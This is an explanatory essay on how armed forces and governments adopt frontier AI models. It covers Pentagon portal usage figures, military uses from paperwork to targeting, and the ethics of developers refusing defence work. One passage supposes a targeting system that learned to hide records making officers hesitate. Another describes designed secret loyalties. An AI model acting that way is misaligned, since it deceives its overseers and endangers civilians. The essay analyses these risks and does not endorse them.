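# Military and government use of advanced AI: why developers withhold it and how states can turn it to harm

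## What state adoption of AI means, and what counts as malevolent use

Governments have used artificial intelligence for decades, in missile guidance, tax audits and mail sorting. In the mid-2020s they began to buy the general-purpose models that companies also sell to the public, and to offer them to most of their staff. "State adoption of AI" now covers both a clerk who drafts a letter with ChatGPT and an officer who sees a list of targets proposed by AI. Much of the argument about military AI goes wrong because people confuse these two uses.

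The most visible buyer is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, though only Congress can change its legal name. A presidential order of September 2026 also requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence, but a US agency that uses the term in late 2026 usually means the same software it used to call "artificial intelligence".

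### What a state gets when it gets a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of those in government use are large language models, which take in text and compute a likely continuation, piece by piece. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the continuations are good. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has them can run and alter it. Most customers never have the weights and instead send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone may download their weights.

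Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and a defence ministry can use it to teach a model military abbreviations. Fine-tuning also produces most refusals, in which a model declines a user's request. Because refusals are learned and stored in the same parameters as the model's grammar and arithmetic, more training can weaken them. Many developers add separate filters that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the servers can switch those off.

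A usage policy sets out the developer's rules on what customers may do. The developer enforces it by monitoring traffic and closing accounts. This usually isn't possible on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with clearance, because the developer can't see the traffic. The contract may also replace the policy with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for whatever the law permits.

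A harmful request can fail because the model refuses it, a filter blocks it, the contract forbids it, or the official using the model declines to make it. A state that holds the model's weights and has signed an "any lawful use" contract can remove nearly every obstacle except the law and the official's own refusal.

An agent is a model connected to other software and allowed to carry out a series of steps, such as searching files and sending messages, without a new instruction for each one.

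### GenAI.mil and its user counts

The Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a web portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. At first it offered only Google's Gemini models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was not added, because the company and the department had fallen out over limits on its use. The portal's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

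Before GenAI.mil launched, "maybe 80,000" people across the department used AI, as estimated by Cameron Stanley, the head of its AI office. Two months after the launch, the portal had passed one million unique users, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The latest figures come from Stanley's remarks in September 2026, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports as up to 2 million users a week and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, puts slightly higher. It seems safe to say that about 2 million people use the portal in a busy week, more than half of a workforce of roughly 3.5 million. Heavy users are a smaller group, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

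These numbers need some care, because officials do not always count the same thing. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the portal at all in its first six months, and "tens of millions" of prompts between them. That is roughly a dozen to sixty prompts per person in half a year, so Michael's figure looks much more like a count of everyone who had ever logged in than of daily users. The agent counts are also imprecise. The CDAO wrote of hundreds of thousands of agents, while Stanley spoke of more than 100,000 custom ones, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. Adoption has clearly been fast, but it is harder to tell how much work has moved to the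 models, and all these figures come from the institution that promotes the portal.

Civilian agencies have a counterpart in USAi, a shared platform that the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, launched in August 2025. It was free at first and now carries a fee, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*

### From paperwork to weapons

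The department groups its priority uses of AI as organisational, intelligence or warfighting, according to the website of its Joint Tactical Networking Center (JTNC). These categories are too broad for judging harm, since "warfighting" could include both a fuel forecast and a target list. It helps more to ask how many steps lie between the model's output and an injured person.

Office work is the military use of AI furthest from combat. Defence officials have used GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Army recruiters have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which according to MeriTalk uses approved guidance to answer questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. A wrong answer may keep an applicant from getting a job. A false sentence in a report to Congress can do more damage, since Congress relies partly on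 such reports to oversee the department.

Intelligence analysts can use AI to process more material than any staff could read and pick out what matters. During the US campaign against Iran in 2026, engineers at Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access to bases and airspace. This was closer to compiling a press digest than to spying. The stakes are higher when AI draws inferences from many sources. MeriTalk recounts an example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, who imagined an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. If someone asked which units would struggle over the next sixty days, the system could produce an assessment of military weakness that no single document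 contained. The same method works on people, by combining records of purchases, journeys and messages that may each reveal little.

The military also uses AI for planning. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that the engineers who built the cable tool made about 33 applications, including that one, in the campaign's first two weeks. Others predicted demand for munitions and summarized a day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. About half of the 33 remained in use. All of this comes from one official's interview with one outlet, so the time savings are claims rather than measurements.

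Cyber operations can do harm with no further physical step, because the software acts directly on other people's networks. US Army Cyber Command uses AI to operate, defend and attack networks. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that humans still supervised all of this work, while a board decided, task by task, which agents might eventually run alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that he also said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If that is even roughly right, the board will face considerable pressure to let agents run alone.

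The final step of surveillance is to identify a person to an official who has power over them. In 2025, US immigration officers began to use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government photographs. The app is not a frontier model, and older, narrower AI still does much of the work of surveillance. Frontier models can also read and connect the information that older systems collect.

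Militaries usually select targets with a decision-support system, software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a human to decide on. Palantir built the main American one, the Maven Smart System. Court filings revealed in June 2026 that a government version of Grok had run inside Maven during the Iran campaign. According to Stanley, the system supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes, though the figure does not show how much of the target selection Grok did. The CDAO's listed projects with the US command for the Indo-Pacific also include a plan to deploy "initial targeting agents" within a year.

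The last category is weapons that carry the software themselves. Ukrainian forces fly drones that can hold course to a target after jamming has cut the radio link. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot has already picked the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, and the department has a separate directive for such weapons.

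This order reflects how directly each use causes harm, not the scale of the harm, and a surveillance system can damage more lives than a missile. One product can also support uses at different points in the order, as Maven did by handling both munitions forecasts and target lists. A developer that agrees to supply "logistics only" therefore depends on someone else's software to keep logistics separate from targeting.

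### Three meanings of "malevolent"

People who warn of malevolent AI often mean different failures. Suppose a decision-support system proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a missile destroys what turns out to be a clinic.

The officer may have wanted the clinic gone and knowingly used an ordinary model to find it and write up the justification. This would be misuse, and inspecting the model would not reveal it because the model has no defect. Greater accuracy would make the harm worse by helping him find the clinic.

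The officer may instead have been honest but mistaken about the system, which someone at the ministry or a contractor had trained to rate buildings in one ethnic group's districts as hostile. A 2016 paper by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy on how someone might create a malevolent AI covers this kind of harmful design. Harmful design also includes secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose.

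Alternatively, nobody may have wanted the clinic destroyed. The developer had rewarded the system in training whenever officers approved its proposals, so the system had learned to leave out records that make officers hesitate. In this case, the system acquired the harmful aim through training. "Malevolent" is a strained word for this, since the system need not hate anyone or feel anything. It applies only in the sense that the system steers towards an outcome its makers and users would reject, and keeps doing so when something gets in the way.

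The clinic may also have been hit by mistake, because the map was out of date, or by accident, because the missile's guidance failed. A rough way to tell error and accident from the other explanations is to ask what happens once the information is corrected. If someone marks the clinic on the map, an officer who was mistaken, using a system that was also mistaken, stops targeting it. An officer who wanted it destroyed looks for another pretext, and a system with a harmful aim, whether designed or acquired, may propose the same strike on other grounds. The test is imperfect, since one corrected entry might also remove the effect of a crude built-in bias, but it explains why accuracy testing is good at finding errors and does little against misuse.

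Error is a real risk, because language models sometimes produce convincing but false text, and the Department of Defense office meant to guard against this is thinly staffed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. It also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A commander who knows this and still fields an untested system is reckless, even without intending harm. The term "malevolent use" is best reserved for use meant to dominate, repress or harm people without legitimate authority, which excludes such recklessness, though the commander still deserves blame.

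Weak oversight also makes it harder to tell afterwards which of these things occurred, because outsiders can see the destroyed building but not who decided what. In November 2026, a former US military official warned Vincent of AI being "misused or misapplied", citing the lack of transparency. By then, the department had removed most names and posts from its AI office's website and would not confirm who ran the Maven programme.

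### Why people disagree about the same tool

The definition above depends heavily on "legitimate authority", and states disagree about what that is. A program that ranks missile launchers by the threat they pose is a means of defence to a country that expects an attack, but the country that owns the launchers may see it as preparation for a first strike. Both countries can describe the software accurately. Their dispute is about the war, so examining the model's weights will not settle it.

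Whether a use is lawful, whether it is legitimate and whom it harms are best treated as separate questions. International law treats the decision to go to war separately from conduct within it, so an aggressor can choose its targets lawfully, and a country defending itself can commit war crimes. Domestic law also applies, but the government concerned may be able to rewrite it.

Legitimacy concerns whether the people giving the orders have a rightful claim to do so, and whether anyone can hold them to account. A parliament under one party's control can pass a statute that lets the state monitor every journalist, which makes the monitoring lawful at home but still repressive. Harm needs a separate assessment because lawful and legitimate uses can still cause it. For example, a strike can satisfy the laws of war and serve an elected government's defence, yet kill a family next door. A use can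 also be unlawful or illegitimate without having caused harm. A secret loyalty that nobody has yet activated has hurt no one, but its owner has no right to it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense was partly about this distinction. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all "lawful purposes", which makes legality the only test. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, even if the law allowed them. Even someone who thinks the company overstepped, because elected governments rather than vendors should settle such matters, can see that the two sides were answering different questions.

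## Why a developer might refuse to supply defence agencies, and the case against refusing

A company can refuse to supply armed forces at all, even for routine work such as payroll, or it can supply them but refuse particular uses. Anthropic refused particular uses. Its models were already running on classified networks when its dispute with the Department of Defense began. In a television interview reported by PPC Land, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company supported 98 to 99 percent of potential uses. By contrast, the Google employees who protested against a drone contract in 2018 wanted their company out of "the business of war" altogether.

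Most arguments for refusal support one of these positions much better than the other. A language model that is too error-prone to choose targets may still be good enough to sort invoices. But if helping an army makes a company complicit in what the army does, sorting its invoices might count as help too.

### Complicity: Wiener's letter and the Maven protest

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did military research during the Second World War and developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company who was working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, argued roughly as follows:

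1. Whoever knowingly supplies the ideas behind a weapon shares responsibility for what people do with it.
2. Once information about a weapon spreads, someone will almost certainly use the weapon.
3. Guided missiles have no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.
4. So anyone who hands over the paper takes part in killing civilians.

Later events have weakened the middle premises. Several more states have built nuclear weapons since 1947, and none has used one in war. Some guided missiles now shoot down other missiles headed for cities, although Wiener wrote that such weapons gave civilians at home no protection. The first premise still holds, but it now supports a narrower conclusion. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and Wiener's reasoning counts against those that lead to killing. It applies to the others only if every kind of help to an army counts as taking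 part.

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google insisted that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reports. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter rejecting this defence. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, in the text published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. They thought Google would still be morally responsible, even though its software would only pick out objects in video and military personnel would decide whether to fire.

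It is hard to say where this kind of responsibility stops, since a firm that sells an army boots also helps it fight. The AI principles Google published later in 2018 include some factors that help in judging this, including how close a technology is to a harmful use, whether others can offer it too, and whether the company supplies a general tool or builds a custom one. By these measures, a company bears a good deal of responsibility for providing custom analysis of drone footage and very little for providing an email account.

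Supporters of military work have a stronger reply than the one about boots, which is that a developer who withholds a good tool may bear some responsibility for what happens without it. If an invaded country loses a city because its analysts worked too slowly, the people who kept the software from them can't simply call themselves uninvolved. The strength of this argument depends on whether letting harm happen is as bad as helping to cause it, which moral philosophers have long disputed. Amodei evidently gives the argument some weight. Fortune (2026) reports that he told CBS News, "I believe we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries," and named China and Russia.

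The Maven protest also produced an argument that applies to almost any military contract. Peter Asaro asked whether a global company with intimate access to billions of lives should use its technology to bolster one country's military dominance. He and other scholars backed the employees in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) hosts. People in many countries trust Google with their data, and an army may one day point its weapons at some of them. On this argument, Google would betray their trust by helping that army. The objection would hold even if the system were perfectly accurate. It is weaker against a company that mostly serves businesses at home, and a promise never to use customers' data in military work would answer part of it. The employees also cited Google's reach to answer the excuse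 that Microsoft and Amazon were doing the same work. In their own letter, quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they wrote that the company's history, its motto and its "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" set it apart.

None of this seems to have ended the contract. More than a dozen employees resigned, and in June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the deal lapse in March 2019. The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) relays a report that she gave the backlash as the reason. Employees had warned in the letter that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. Letting the contract lapse was a real sacrifice, because the company had described it as worth $9 million but expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). Still, stopping because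 staff are angry does not mean the company accepts that they are right, and it may well start again when they are less angry or the contracts are larger.

### Secret work

Wiener also complained that the military had restricted conversation during the wartime atomic programme, even among scientists on the same project. He thought that if this continued in peacetime, scientists would no longer answer for anything they made and would end up handing unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

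The argument is that outsiders find many of the mistakes and abuses that insiders miss or hide, so a developer who takes on secret work gives up one of the main ways of finding out that it is doing harm. Maven is a small example. According to The Intercept, Google had tried to conceal its part in the programme by working through a contractor, ECS Federal. Google's employees could not have objected to the contract if they had not known about it.

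There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a ministry published the conditions in which its target-recognition software fails, the enemy would create those conditions. Work kept secret from the public can still be open to inspectors, judges and legislators with security clearance. The main disagreement is over whether those people do their job. In the United States, the thin staffing of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division gives some reason for doubt.

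Even if oversight is poor, a developer shouldn't necessarily refuse to supply defence agencies, because the government can do the same work in secret with another company, perhaps one whose staff would be slower to object. Secrecy is a better reason to set conditions, such as access for cleared outside evaluators, than to refuse all the work. If the government won't accept those conditions, the developer has reason to refuse the classified part, but secrecy gives it no reason to keep a model off an unclassified network.

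A public refusal can also reduce secrecy. Wiener knew that the missile engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and called his own protest merely *pro forma*. He was glad of it anyway, because it let him raise the moral question with other scientists. Similarly, without Amodei's public statement in 2026, far fewer people would know which uses the two sides had been arguing about.

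### Losing control of the technology: DeepMind

TIME reported in 2024 that when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) described the promise to Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as a contract he had signed. Hassabis did not dispute that description, but he denied having compromised. The exact terms of the promise are not public.

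The promise weakened gradually. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work, but the board met only once and was replaced by Google's general AI principles, which did not rule out military customers. DeepMind tried and failed to gain more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 it merged with Google's other AI team. By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology as part of its cloud software, and its customers included the Israeli defence ministry. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

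This history suggests an argument for refusing early. A developer controls the first transfer of its technology but often has little control afterwards. New owners, resellers and officials can all put the technology to new uses, and the developer may be unable to take it back or even find out. If some of the likely later uses are unacceptable, the developer can reliably prevent them only before the first transfer.

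There is good evidence that a developer may not find out when a government customer misuses its AI. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company saw little of what government customers did on its systems, so it might be unable to check whether they were breaking its rules against violence. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking management to investigate military use and end it. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, replied that customers were legally bound by Google's terms. Even if they were, a company can't enforce its terms against breaches it can't see. Anthropic has had the same problem. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which, according to Amnesty International, 156 people died. He added that such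 a use would not have crossed either of the company's red lines.

The argument that a transfer can't be undone is strong against supplying a model's weights, since the company can't take them back. It is fairly weak against supplying a service, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can close the account.

DeepMind is also an awkward example for people who want a blanket refusal, because it had a promise that covered all military use. That promise failed because nobody outside Google could enforce it.

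Some people conclude that a careful supplier can do more good by working with defence agencies than by refusing. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, and notice when something is going wrong. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists five ways in which a supplier can shape what a military does without holding any rank in it. The supplier can build its own rules into the model, change the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, keep its inner workings secret, and let officers get used to the supplier's way of doing things. Wei and Shu regard all five as dangers to the state, but a supplier could also use them to restrain a state from doing harm.

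A supplier's threat to withdraw can influence the military only if the military would miss the product and the company is willing to lose the money. Anthropic met both conditions better than most, and while it was a supplier it placed limits on its own models, at least on paper. But in September 2026 the Department of Defense said it had stopped using the company's products.

### Unreliable weapons

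In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei refused two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. His reasons for each are different enough to need separate treatment.

Amodei argued that the best current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He said a company should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians, so Anthropic would not yet sell its models for this purpose. He also doubted that such weapons could match the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, which he said did not exist. The refusal was provisional. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defence, and offered to help the department make them more reliable. He said the department did not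 accept the offer.

Better engineering could remove this objection, so it can't justify a permanent ban on autonomous weapons, let alone a refusal to supply an army's logistics staff. People who think no machine should ever decide to kill a person need a different argument. Hassabis may be one of them, since he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that he did not think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", without tying this to their error rate.

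A model's reliability has to be compared with that of soldiers, who also misidentify targets, especially when they are tired or under fire. If a weapon that used a model made fewer such mistakes than soldiers do, withholding the model would protect nobody. Settling this would require measuring both error rates in battlefield conditions, and Amodei's statement contains no such figures. His position depends on the reasonable assumption that whoever wants to field a new weapon has to show that it works.

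The comparison with soldiers leads to the most humane argument for supplying armed forces. Armed forces will carry out strikes anyway, the argument goes, and better information lets them hit fewer of the wrong people, so a developer that cares about civilians should provide it. This argument is plausible for many decision-support systems and may hold for some weapons.

But this argument assumes that the number of strikes stays about the same. Suppose software cuts the share of strikes that hit the wrong building from 10% to 5%, but also produces target lists so quickly that commanders order 300 strikes instead of 100. The number of wrongly hit buildings then rises from 10 to 15. Accuracy also doesn't help civilians whom an officer means to kill, as in the case of the clinic. The argument works best where commanders want to spare civilians and something other than the supply of targets limits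 how often they strike. A developer could ask about both conditions before it signs a contract.

### Surveillance, and who should decide

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should not supply its models for mass domestic surveillance. The law already lets the US government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently nobody had the staff to combine such records for a whole population, but AI now makes this possible. The law therefore permits a kind of surveillance that legislators never had to consider, and a company that agrees to "any lawful use" agrees to that too. This objection does not depend on models making errors, and better models would strengthen it.

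The argument applies only to a particular use, and only to people at home. Amodei's statement supports lawful foreign intelligence, but foreigners whose records end up in the same kind of system might ask why the argument doesn't cover them too. He could answer that a government that watches its own voters gains power over the people who are supposed to control it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the case depend more on democracy than on privacy.

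The main argument against Amodei's position also appeals to democracy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the company decides which lawful things the army may do, it exercises a power nobody gave it. On this view, a supplier that finds surveillance law too loose should lobby Congress like everyone else and meanwhile deliver what it has sold. Wei and Shu give the idea a technical form, which they call decision sovereignty. A state has it when it controls which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are divided among models, when models change, what they refuse, what the logs record and who approves the final action.

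Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the Department of Defense, not private companies, makes military decisions, that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation, and that the department may choose other contractors. But he does not concede that Anthropic must sell. He seems right on this limited point. The principle that elected governments decide on defence covers what a government may do, and showing that a particular company has to help requires a further argument. Wei and Shu's own remedy does not depend on companies having a duty to help. They want armed forces to treat models as replaceable parts of a system the state controls, and to ask of each supplier whether the mission could continue without it. A ministry with such a system would have little reason to care about one company's objections.

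The democratic argument is much stronger when there is no substitute. If only one company could provide something the country badly needed, its refusal would amount to a veto over national policy. That was hardly the case in 2026, when Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed agreements with the Pentagon and only Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Those agreements don't show how quickly another company could take over, however.

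The argument also relies on working elections and courts. It is weakest for domestic surveillance, because a government can use surveillance to weaken the opposition that would hold it to account. It is stronger for foreign wars, at least from the voters' point of view, though the people attacked have no vote.

The two sides may have been closer than they sounded. The department said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of removing humans from targeting decisions, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the dispute could depend on what each side meant by "surveillance" and "autonomous". If the department did not plan these things, a promise not to do them would hardly have restricted it, so its refusal looked suspicious. Officials could reply that any such clause would leave them arguing with a vendor over definitions in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic spokesperson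 worried instead that the "legalese" in the department's last offer would let the department set the safeguards aside at will.

### Arms races and the companies that changed their rules

States adopt military AI partly because they expect their rivals to. Each new supplier speeds up adoption, which leaves less time for testing, and badly tested systems make crises more dangerous. A developer that wants to avoid this might therefore keep its best models out of military systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) support the premises in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They warn of escalation when frontier models help to run military decisions, and they consider existing arms control unprepared for it. The argument applies to command, targeting and weapons, but not to uses such as recruitment chatbots.

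The common argument against refusing is that rivals will arm regardless, and three large developers loosened their rules between 2024 and 2025 at least partly for that reason.

OpenAI was the first to relax its restrictions. Until January 2024, its usage policy explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

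Meta followed in November 2024, allowing US defence agencies and their contractors to use its open-weight Llama models, which it had previously barred from military use. That ban had always been hard to enforce because the weights were open. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones.

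In February 2025, Google removed the list headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its 2018 AI principles, as The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* confirms. Google's *Responsible AI* explained the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and the belief that democracies should lead in AI.

The deleted section ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology that contravenes international law. It was not a ban on military use, as Axios describes it, and the same document promised to continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. So Google had refused particular uses while continuing to serve the military. Hassabis told Perrigo that the principles had not changed, because the company still asked whether a project's benefits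 substantially outweighed its risks. But in 2018 Google had ruled out weapons whatever the benefits, and from 2025 it would weigh their benefits against their risks.

Hassabis gave two reasons for the change. He said good models are now so widely available that withholding one achieves little, and that Google has a duty to help democracies where it is "uniquely suited" to do so. These reasons are in tension, because the first implies that others could replace Google's help and the second implies that they couldn't. He partly resolved this by separating general models, which he regards as commodities, from custom work, for which he named cyber defence and biosecurity. That is a decent case for custom defensive projects, but it does not justify custom work on weapons, for which the duty to help democracies would have to be reason enough on its own.

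Wiener had faced the problem of rivals much earlier. James Fenwick, a columnist for the American socialist weekly Labor Action, wrote in April 1947 that Wiener's refusal was honourable but "of limited utility". He added that critics with lower morals had attacked it successfully because their logic was more consistent (Fenwick, 1947, *Pure Science*). Wiener more or less agreed. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) wrote that if scientists like him suppressed their work on automatic machinery, it would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He nevertheless advised them to keep to fields far from war, such as physiology, and to help the public understand what was coming. His position is consistent if he refused in order to avoid contributing to harm himself, but his refusal would have made little sense as a plan for stopping missiles.

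Likewise, a developer today that refuses because it does not want to take part in killing need not predict what its rivals will do. If its aim is to slow an arms race, it has to consider how they will respond, and refusing alone will probably fail. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the nuclear arms race slowed because adversaries made agreements and inspectors checked them. Under one treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help create one. A developer can do that work and still refuse to build weapons.

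Employees may have more power than their companies when they refuse defence work, because a government can often replace a supplier, while skilled researchers are scarce. In 2018 the Maven letter helped to end Google's Pentagon contract. Google signed a new Pentagon agreement in 2026, and more than 600 of its employees objected in an open letter. Fortune reported that by May, DeepMind workers were organising through the Communication Workers Union to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI.

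## How a commercial model reaches the armed forces and what the contracts allow

Before the Department of Defense uses a commercial model, it signs an agreement with the developer, and security officials approve the computers that will run the model. A cloud company may host the model, and a contractor may build it into other software. Whether the developer can enforce the limits in its contract depends largely on who, at each step, holds the weights, can read the logs (the record of what users asked and what the model answered) and controls updates.

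### The July 2025 agreements

The department's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July, with a ceiling of $200 million each. Actual spending may be lower. The awards were prototype agreements called "other transactions", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing.

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains why the type of agreement matters. When an agency buys software as an ordinary commercial product, the contract starts from the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy. An "other transaction" has no default terms, so the two sides negotiate their own, which can give the department broad rights or include restrictions the company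 wants. Tillipman adds that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, which makes the dispute over AI companies' limits less novel than it looked.

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 agreements comes from documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

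All four agreements also provided for the department and the companies to share information. The department could give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the department on how well their models performed and what future ones might do, and would comment on its AI strategy. Google was to report on how adversaries used AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

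This makes it harder for the companies to present themselves as sellers of a general tool. Under Google's 2018 principles, custom work was a reason for greater responsibility, and a company that helps shape its customer's strategy and refines its models for military problems is doing something close to custom work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, went further, telling The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract wording the outlet quotes is broader and vaguer. It lists "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas in which the companies would refine their models.

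The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. She has a point, since a company has little reason to talk a large customer out of buying. But the developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else, so the department should still ask them, and it could pay for an independent assessment too.

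As far as outsiders can tell, the developers kept their model weights at this stage. They had promised the department access to their best models, which a company can provide from its own servers.

### From security clearance to the officer's screen

Before a model can handle military data, the department has to approve the computing environment it runs in, which it grades by Impact Level. Level 5, which ChatGPT and Grok reached on GenAI.mil, covers the most sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent. Level 6 is for secret data, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. These grades concern data protection, not accuracy, so a model running at Level 7 can still confuse a barracks with a hospital. Approval alone also doesn't change who holds the weights, reads the logs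 or controls updates.

A model for a classified network has to run on machines inside that network, so a copy of the weights has to be there too. Whether officials could copy or alter those weights depends on who operates the machines.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's classified service as "cloud-only". OpenAI says it runs the "safety stack" itself, including the filters known as classifiers, and decides when to update them. It also says it does not install models on "edge" devices, such as the computer aboard a drone. On this account, OpenAI sees enough traffic to check for forbidden uses. The company has not said who stores the logs, how much of them its staff can read, or whether the department could delay an update.

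Other developers seem to have kept less control over their safeguards. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform by February 2026, while OpenAI planned to offer ChatGPT with its usual restrictions.

The armed forces often get a commercial model through a contractor. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The officer works in Palantir's software, which passes requests to the model and displays the answers. As Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, such deals can spread rights over several contracts, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not settle how soldiers use its model. A limit that appears in the developer's contract with Palantir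 but not in Palantir's contract with the department may not bind the department. The logs are also less useful to the developer in this arrangement, even if it can read them. A request to rank twenty buildings by importance could come from a relief planner or a targeting cell, and the contractor's software has that information but the model may not. This may help explain why Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike.

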